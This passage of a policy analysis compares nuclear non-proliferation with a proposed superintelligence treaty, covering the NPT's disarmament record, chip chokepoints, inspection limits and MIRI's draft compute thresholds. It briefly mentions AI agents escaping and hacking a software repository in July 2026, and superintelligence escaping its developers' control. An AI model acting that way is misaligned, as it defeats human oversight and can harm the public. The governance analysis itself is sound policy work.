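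States without nuclear weapons are not persuaded. The New Agenda Coalition, whose six members include Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, complained after the 2026 review conference that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. Iran went further, accusing the United States, Britain and France of a "manifest violation". Kristensen and his colleagues say, more cautiously, that the nuclear states' apparent plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely conflict with the treaty's "objective and spirit".

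At that conference, which ended on 22 May, the five worked together despite their quarrels to weaken the disarmament section of the draft by removing specific commitments, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that were removed or made vaguer, including criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. The draft also lost a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

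The conference still failed, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran rejected. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement, the first over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East and the second over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all three failures to disputes over disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blamed the 2026 failure on both the Iran war and the unwillingness of the five to discuss disarmament seriously.

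### What Article VI requires in law

In July 1996, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, as Peace and Health Blog's *advisory opinion of the international court of justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) recounts. On this reading, good-faith talks that lead nowhere do not satisfy Article VI. The court was answering a question from the UN General Assembly about whether nuclear weapons were lawful. Its opinion was advisory, so it does not bind states, and it set no deadline.

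The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, sought a binding judgment from the International Court of Justice. It filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states in April 2014, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. Of the three, only Britain had joined the NPT, so only the case against Britain concerned duties under Article VI.

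In October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed all three cases without deciding whether any country had broken the law. It dismissed the British case because of the "absence of a dispute" between the two countries (*Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, 2016). The judges in that case split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. No court has ruled on whether a nuclear-weapon state is in breach of Article VI.

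In July 2017, many states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021. *Durable institution under fire?*, a study of the NPT's prospects, attributes the new treaty to frustration over Article VI and notes that unequal obligations have drawn complaints throughout the NPT's history.

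The prohibition treaty, meant as a universal ban on nuclear weapons, now has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all of them boycotted its first review conference, which ended in early December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Nearly all the states that joined had already renounced the bomb under the NPT, so the treaty is best understood as a protest and an attempt to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones.

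### Does vertical proliferation cause horizontal proliferation?

After the 2026 conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their obligations while neglecting their own. Political scientists call this the linkage argument, and it has several versions. A growing arsenal may frighten a rival into building a bomb. States that gave up the bomb in return for a promise may no longer feel bound by their side of the bargain if that promise is broken. And if great powers treat nuclear weapons as essential to their security and standing, other governments may conclude that they need them too.

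Disarmament could also encourage proliferation. Some American allies do without the bomb because American weapons protect them, and deep American cuts might make them reconsider. South Korea reacted in much this way when Nixon withdrew American troops, though those were conventional forces.

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist, examined these possibilities in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) and concluded that both camps had overstated their case. In his view, progress on disarmament can help prevent proliferation, but the effect is modest, varies from country to country and seldom decides a government's policy.

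Matthew Kroenig was more sceptical in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-proliferation* (2016). He found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal over time and other countries' behaviour, including whether they sought the bomb, helped others to get it or supported non-proliferation measures at the UN Security Council. This counts against the simplest version of linkage, in which fewer American warheads directly produce less proliferation. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because governments may judge good faith more by treaties and promises than by the size of a stockpile. Every country also faces the same American arsenal in any given year, so it is hard to separate the arsenal's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

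The timing doesn't suggest a strong link either. NPT membership grew quickly in the 1970s, while the Soviet arsenal was expanding. The deepest cuts to nuclear arsenals came in the 1990s, yet India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. Each of those governments had an enemy nearby. Sweden's prime minister had also said that his country's choice depended on whether West Germany got the bomb, not on the size of the superpowers' arsenals.

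A separate question is whether the NPT restrained anyone. States that never wanted the bomb were the most willing to sign, so simply comparing members with non-members would credit the treaty with restraint that would have happened anyway. To correct for this, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, then compared NPT members with similar countries that had not joined. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

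Their method cannot rule out every hidden difference between the two groups, but the result fits the diplomatic history. It also bears on linkage, which they were not testing. If the NPT limited proliferation while the superpowers ignored Article VI for decades, then it did not need disarmament to work, though disarmament might have made it work better.

Vertical proliferation has a clearer effect on other nuclear states. American officials cite China's build-up as a reason to reject a treaty with Russia alone, and one suggested in February that the United States could put stored warheads back into service. Kristensen and Korda observe that India, whose planners once thought mainly about Pakistan, has been investing in longer-range weapons that seem intended for use against China.

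### Support for inspections and sanctions

A government angry about the lack of progress under Article VI is more likely to refuse new obligations than to seek a bomb. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy said the country would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil has not signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors more access. Disarmament is probably not the only reason, since Brazil also wants to keep its uranium-enrichment technology secret, but the five nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm gives it a respectable argument for refusing.

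Better relations between Washington and Moscow probably did more to get new sanctions on Iran through the Security Council in June 2010 than any sense that the nuclear powers were finally keeping their promise to disarm. The timing fits the linkage argument well, since the United States and Russia had signed New START in April, and in May the NPT's review conference had agreed on a final document, which no conference has managed since. But Russia and China voted for the sanctions, while Brazil and Turkey, the sort of countries that disarmament was supposed to win over, voted against.

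There is therefore better evidence that the nuclear states' record on disarmament affects inspections than that it affects other states' decisions to build the bomb. Weaker inspections still harm the treaty, because it relies on inspectors to find the few states that cheat.

### Leaving the leaders' restraint until later

The states without nuclear weapons had a way to put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states in 1995, when the NPT came up for extension. They could have insisted on a fixed-term extension or made renewal depend on disarmament. Instead they accepted an indefinite extension in return for a set of principles and a stronger review process. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) argues that this threw away an unprecedented opportunity.

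The threat to let the NPT lapse would have been hard to carry out. It would have freed the states without nuclear weapons from their obligations, but also their neighbours, and most of them valued their neighbours' restraint more than they resented the five nuclear-weapon states. Coe and Vaynman argue that this interest in their neighbours' restraint is why the non-nuclear states comply. It also makes them weak enforcers of the nuclear states' promises.

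A superintelligence treaty that left the leading states' restraint to later negotiation would probably have the same weakness. It might stop the technology from spreading, and the leaders would then have little reason to limit themselves. Excluded states could make their consent lapse unless the leaders accepted specific limits by a set date. That would help only if those states were prepared to let the treaty lapse.

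Delay would also matter more than it did with nuclear weapons. Warhead numbers rose for eighteen years after governments signed the NPT, and there was no nuclear war in that time. Superintelligence may be only a few years away, and if the danger is that its developers lose control of it, limits that take effect after they have built it may be useless. Limits would also be harder to negotiate by then. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them," Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting, as quoted in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

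## Does AI share the features that made nuclear non-proliferation possible?

AI shares some, but not all, of the features that made nuclear non-proliferation possible. Nuclear inspectors track a rare, detectable material whose most dangerous use has almost no commercial value, and the governments that agreed to inspections knew what had happened to Hiroshima. The most advanced AI systems also depend on something scarce, the specialised chips used to train them. But private companies build these systems, customers want them, and nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing.

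The answer also depends on which kind of AI is being compared with nuclear weapons. Most critics of the nuclear model have AI in general in mind, including chatbots and software for reading X-rays. A treaty on superintelligence could leave nearly all of that unrestricted, much as the NPT lets hospitals use radioactive isotopes. Some of the usual objections are much weaker against such a narrow treaty, and a few are stronger.

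### The dispute over the analogy

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium, and that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not. Afina and Lewis had already objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that inspectors can detect tiny traces of bomb material, while software is intangible and hard to contain.

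Both pairs of authors prefer other models, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, or the UN agency that sets standards for telecommunications. These bodies make widely used products safer and more compatible. None has had to stop a determined government from building something, so they offer little guidance on superintelligence, though they may be useful models for the rest of AI.

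Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, was more sympathetic to the analogy in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for studies in English, then checked their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

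Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear analogy has uses besides supplying a treaty to copy. Some authors borrow concepts from it, and others draw warnings. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to suggest that states might deter one another's bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them. Toby Ord took Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a warning that AI developers should not leave safety work until the last minute, because secrecy would not keep their rivals far behind. Hatz adds that early plans for international control of atomic energy make it easier to propose something equally radical for AI.

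This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but the review included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it was bound to find that people can draw them. The defence also doesn't refute Horowitz and Kahn's main claim, because a comparison can provide many useful warnings without being a good blueprint.

### A scarce ingredient

The best candidate for an AI equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium is the advanced chip. Even Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the parallel, acknowledged that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated production of the most advanced chips, that TSMC relied on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML, and that Nvidia dominated chip design. Each of these stages of production is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that they can deny it to others, and each is more concentrated than uranium mining.

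Horowitz and Kahn replied that smugglers had reportedly moved large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips into China, that Chinese firms could eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe went further in their chapter for RAND, writing that AI has no chokepoints at all. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that kept producing competitive models despite American restrictions. But a chokepoint can slow a competitor without stopping it, and DeepSeek's success does not show that anyone could build superintelligence without a great many advanced chips.

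A more serious difference is that a trained model can be copied. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, so guarding plutonium limits later bombs as well as the first. A developer needs huge numbers of chips to train a leading model, but the finished model is a file. A thief can copy it, or the developer can publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, noted that the risk of such copying has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Chip controls therefore have to work before training begins, and any dangerous model that already exists needs separate protection.

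In other ways, chips are easier to control than nuclear material. A stockpile of chips falls behind the frontier within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands. Manufacturers could also build chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their own activity, which is impossible with uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) discusses this kind of logging.

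### Peaceful uses and profit

Nuclear technology never had a clean division between peaceful and military work. A 1963 American intelligence estimate, quoted in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*, described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

The bargain worked anyway because a country could have the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology without the bomb. Even the ban on peaceful nuclear explosives deprived countries of almost nothing, because the explosives were useful for little besides heavy digging. The benefits of reactors also turned out to be fairly modest. Horowitz and Kahn put nuclear power's share of the world's energy at less than a tenth.

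The same superintelligent system may be both dangerous and commercially valuable. A model that outperformed every human scientist would be worth a fortune to the company that sold it, but if it were misaligned, using it for civilian purposes would not make it safer. A treaty could still copy Article IV by sharing the AI that exists today, but it would have to withhold the product that investors want most.

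A country gives up less by forgoing superintelligence if the AI it is still permitted is already very useful. Horowitz and Kahn observed that if open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. They meant this as an objection, because it puts many consequential uses of AI beyond the reach of export controls. But it partly helps the case for a treaty aimed only at superintelligence, since countries could keep using those models.

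### Companies as developers

Governments control nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, pointed out that this creates a dilemma for the US government, because strict safety rules might slow the companies that keep the United States ahead. A president who signed a superintelligence treaty would also have to impose it on some of the country's richest companies.

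Private ownership need not rule out inspection, however, because the IAEA has dealt with a commercial industry from the start. Japan argued for especially strict confidentiality rules to protect its companies. Other countries worried that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states eased that fear by volunteering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. According to Baker, the agency reported in 1998 that nobody had substantiated any leak of safeguards information since 1970.

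Commercial development may even make AI easier to monitor, because companies advertise what they build. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly public for this reason. A ban would remove much of that advantage, because anyone who continued the banned work would have good reason to hide it.

### A visible line

A nuclear explosion is very hard to hide. An international network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for nuclear tests, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The explosion also marks a real change in a country's position. As Horowitz and Kahn put it, even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has enormous consequences for international politics, unlike an old and crude AI model.

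They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Even if it is an exception, other governments might recognise superintelligence only after somebody had built it, which would be too late for a ban.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, in which trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. There is no comparable method for identifying a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what is happening inside a neural network, but they cannot yet produce evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive.

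Negotiators would therefore have to draw the line at something measurable, such as training compute, and accept that the line would be partly arbitrary. The nuclear line is also less clear than it looks, since Iran enriched uranium nearly to weapons grade without leaving the NPT. A superintelligence treaty would have to ban some of the steps towards superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself.

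### Fear of the technology

Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas everyone knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what nuclear weapons do. There is more evidence now, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but the hack of a software repository in that incident was far less destructive than a nuclear attack on a city.

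Still, fear of the bomb did less for nuclear control than this comparison implies. The Baruch Plan failed even though Hiroshima was a recent memory. Much like the historian Leopoldo Nuti, Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviewed, trace the NPT to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some understanding of what stability would mean.

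A near miss can also persuade governments to accept stricter oversight. They agreed to tougher nuclear inspections after learning that Iraq had run part of its secret programme in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was visiting. An AI accident might have the same effect if it frightened governments but did only as much damage as they could recover from.

### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe have a more general theory that uses two properties to explain why some technologies are hard to bring under arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, given what the equipment looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. The more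 widely they use it, the more likely inspectors are to see secrets unrelated to the treaty.

Governments can usually cope with either of these problems alone. Navies and merchants use ships for many purposes, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. By contrast, the civilian and military uses of nuclear plants look alike, but the plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they raised no fears about secrets outside it.

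If a technology has both problems, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much information. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information inspections disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

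Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 29 cases drawn from 24 weapon technologies, counting some technologies more than once because they had changed. They judged that 23 of the cases strongly supported the theory. The evidence for the dead zone is thinner, because only five cases fall in it. One is the motor vehicle, which governments do not seem to have tried to limit. Another is biological weapons, on which governments did reach a treaty, though without any means of verifying it.

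Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They argue that inspectors checking a large model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, and no leading state would show those to a rival.

A ban on superintelligence would cover both military and civilian AI, so inspectors would not have to tell one from the other. But they would have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, which could be just as hard from the outside. They would also still see things that their hosts wanted to keep secret.

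Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware or embedding digital watermarks in it. That might let governments keep track of one another's AI weapons, but it would not help much with a civilian superintelligence, which would carry no military watermark and could still escape its developers' control.

The history of missile controls offers some encouragement, because a technology can become easier to monitor. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets were not, and the superpowers could agree on limits without inspections.

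### An inspector at the National Security Agency

Suppose a treaty forbade training runs above a certain size, and China asked to check a data centre belonging to the National Security Agency, the American service that intercepts foreign communications. Satellite pictures and the site's electricity supply would show inspectors roughly how much computing it could do, but not what it was doing. The chips that train a large model can also run an existing model over millions of intercepted messages. To rule out a forbidden training run, the inspectors would want to see the programs or records of past jobs. Either could reveal whose communications the agency was reading and how, and the targets would presumably include the Chinese government.

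The United States would refuse such a request from China, and China would refuse one from the United States for the same reason. If the treaty exempted intelligence agencies, each government would have a large, well-guarded place to cheat. An IAEA inspector can count fuel rods without forcing this choice, because the rods contain no information about other secrets.

### Baker's case for inspecting chips

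Mauricio Baker, who did most of the research for his report as a contractor for OpenAI, thinks there may be a way round this. Treaty members would require the chips used for very large training runs to have built-in mechanisms, such as the tamper-evident log, that could show whether their owner had kept to the rules. Inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be and that nobody had interfered with the mechanisms, without needing to read the agency's files.

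Nuclear rivals have accepted something similar at very secret sites. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors in. Under New START, the hosts opened the front end of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. At the National Security Agency, the equivalent would be a log that inspectors could use to check whether the chips had been used in a forbidden training run, without learning anything about the intercepts.

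Baker expects three main obstacles: secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal powers and precedents. He argues that, with enough preparation, none would be worse than obstacles that nuclear agreements have already overcome. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, if the rules covered only very large training runs.

Preparation is the difficult part. Somebody has to develop chip mechanisms that are secure, affordable and private, and intelligence agencies have to believe that they contain no back door. Baker also wants governments to start with a limited system and expand it, as the IAEA did. The agency began with research reactors, moved on to all declared nuclear facilities, and only began looking for undeclared ones in the 1990s, more than thirty years after it was founded. If superintelligence is a few years away, governments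 do not have time to expand a system that slowly.

The nuclear record also suggests that chip inspections would be weakest at finding secret sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the NPT's standard safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead sought a bomb by building secret plants, which those safeguards failed to reveal. Similarly, logs on declared chips would not help inspectors find undeclared data centres. The nuclear failures were survivable because none of the four countries had acquired a bomb by the time others discovered its secret work or it gave up, but failing to detect even one superintelligence project might not be survivable.

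Baker disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe less than it appears. Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors have to look inside the AI, while Baker wants them to check only what the chips have done. If engineers can build a mechanism for this that rival states trust, a limit on the size of training runs could escape the dead zone. A rule about what a model can do, or how safe it must be, could not escape so easily, because somebody would have to test the model itself. A flat ban on large training runs is therefore more practical to inspect than a treaty that lets the leading states advance whenever they meet safety conditions.

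### Which differences matter for a treaty

| Difference from nuclear weapons | Effect on a superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms may make superintelligence possible with few chips | Would defeat any treaty |
| Anyone can copy a trained model | Would defeat any treaty once a dangerous model had spread |
| Inspecting a data centre may expose unrelated secrets | Could defeat any treaty that binds the leading states |
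| The leading states do not agree on how great the danger is | Could defeat any treaty that binds the leading states |
| No explosion marks the moment of success | Defeats a copy of the NPT; a limit on training could replace the test |
| Civilian systems may be as dangerous as military ones, and very profitable | Defeats a copy of the NPT, which leaves civilian work open under inspection |
| Companies do most of the development | Defeats a copy of the NPT that addresses only governments' own programmes |
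| A few firms dominate the supply of the best chips | Makes AI easier to control, for as long as it lasts |
| Chips go out of date and could log their own use | Makes AI easier to control, if the logs work |

The two differences that would defeat any treaty do not yet rule one out, because nobody has built superintelligence and the leading developers still need enormous numbers of chips. Both differences will probably become more serious as algorithms improve and strong models spread, so a treaty that is practical now might not be in ten years.

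The inspection problem is less of an obstacle to a cartel than to a universal ban. A cartel of AI powers could exempt itself from inspection, as the NPT exempts the weapons programmes of the five nuclear-weapon states. Its members could refuse chips to outsiders, and inspect any they did supply, without admitting foreign inspectors to their own intelligence agencies. Only a treaty that restrained the AI powers themselves would require that access.

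## What would a superintelligence treaty with no exempt states require?

A superintelligence treaty with no exempt states would have to stop the United States and China from training more powerful general models, and let each check that the other had stopped. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, many adapted from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements.

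### What the draft borrows from the NPT

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, try to, or let anyone within its borders do so. Article I of the NPT, by contrast, restricts only what the five nuclear-weapon states pass on to others. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, the MIRI draft also requires parties to prevent work that would "materially advance" towards it. The NPT has no equivalent rule against preparatory work such as enriching uranium.

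The draft keeps much of the rest of the NPT's structure. Parties accept inspections, may still use AI within the limits, and refuse to supply chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. The draft drops the NPT's exempt class and needs no equivalent of Article VI, because the vertical limit applies to the leading AI states from the start.

Countries that stayed out of the treaty would fare worse than India, Pakistan and Israel have under the NPT. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war, so Article I of its draft treaty allows only parties to own chips or factories that could lead to one. A treaty cannot bind a country that has not signed it, so in practice the rule would depend on export controls and, as a last resort, force.

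Leaving would also be harder than under the NPT. A party could withdraw on the same grounds, but it would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. By contrast, North Korea still had its nuclear facilities intact when it left the NPT.

### The limits on training

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for this ability, so the treaty relies on limits that apply much earlier in AI development. Anyone who exceeds them without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

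The draft treaty would let a developer carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP.

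MIRI deliberately set its ceiling on training compute below what developers had already used, much as the naval treaty of 1922 made its parties scrap battleships they had already built. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much by further training.

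In 2023, before MIRI's draft, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide cap on training compute. It also included emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers, but they left the agency that would enforce the cap to later negotiations. MIRI's draft is much longer, largely because MIRI tried to settle in advance how to find hidden clusters of chips and what to do when better methods make a fixed cap easier to get round.

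### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a ceiling on training unless they know where the chips are. Under Article V, each party would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips into sites it had declared and opened to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than almost any individual would spend but within reach of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

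MIRI chose sixteen partly by working out how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the ceiling:

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very good, because of its size and power use |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Poor |

Clusters of between a hundred and a thousand chips are a problem because inspectors might well miss one, and it could break the ceiling in weeks or months. This would not produce superintelligence with today's methods, since a thousand H100s would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but more efficient methods could remove that protection.

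Many chips are already missing from official records. MIRI estimates that smugglers have probably moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Investigators would trace these chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records with owners' declarations, looking for unexplained electricity use, and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. New chips would be easier to track, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a declared site. Most of the factories are in Taiwan, whose legal status complicates any treaty. MIRI suggests copying the three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections, although it is not a party to the NPT.

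Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun some of the work an operator had reported to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would obstruct training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. MIRI expects tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years to develop, so the early system would depend heavily on people and cameras.

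Inspections of military and intelligence sites fall into Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", because inspectors might see other secrets. MIRI would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at these sites, but would not exempt them. It admits that other parties might find the different treatment unfair.

### Why a ceiling on training is not enough

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. MIRI relies on an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. Suppose a model takes *C* FLOP to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. A run at the treaty's ceiling will match that model after *t* years, where

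*t* = log(*C* / 10²⁴) / log *g*

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the ceiling. *t* is about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, and about 2.6 years if it improves sixfold each year.

The rule on unmonitored chips would weaken just as fast. At the threefold rate, the limit would have to fall from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. One or two years later, it would cover ordinary home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

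Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty that capped compute but did not restrict research could therefore fail with little warning. To address this, MIRI's Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run across many small sites.

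### What Anthropic's figures imply

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They include some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese technology news report. For those models, the hundredfold gap in the sum above is a maximum. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, but it is easy to see how much a smaller one would matter:

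| Compute used for a model today | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches it, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 | 1.3 |

These times assume that research continues. If Article VIII worked, progress would slow and the thresholds would last longer. But it could not undo progress made before governments signed, and MIRI chose its numbers for the algorithms of mid-2025. At the threefold rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The margin MIRI left below the state of the art at that time is already gone. DeepSeek-V3 was not a superintelligence, so the ceiling may still be safe, but a government signing the draft today would have good reason to ask for a lower one.

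Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion about domestic regulation. According to IT之家, he said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP instead since June. McCandlish also expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow.

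*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because small unmonitored clusters might become dangerous soon. Another user replied that the word "most" still allows for the largest Claude models to have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. That reading is fair, and it makes the immediate danger smaller than the headline figure suggests. But it helps a treaty only briefly, because the smaller models show what better methods can do with the same compute.

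### Could a treaty measure something else?

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would catch a developer who reached the same result with fewer chips.

But a limit on pretraining loss would miss the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of general capability. Its o3 model had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss would have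 stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so a compute ceiling covers it, whereas a limit on loss would miss it. A treaty could use both limits, but hostile governments would find loss much harder to check, because developers' scores are not directly comparable and inspectors would have to test the model itself. With a compute limit, inspectors could at least start from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

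### Policing research

Article VIII is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. It would not restrict research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis and climate modelling. A technical body would sort the rest into research that may continue under supervision and research that must stop. Parties could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden kind.

MIRI thinks enforcement is feasible because few people can do this work. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them and track where they work, and the United States and China could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and an offer of asylum. There are also precedents for paying experts to do other work, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

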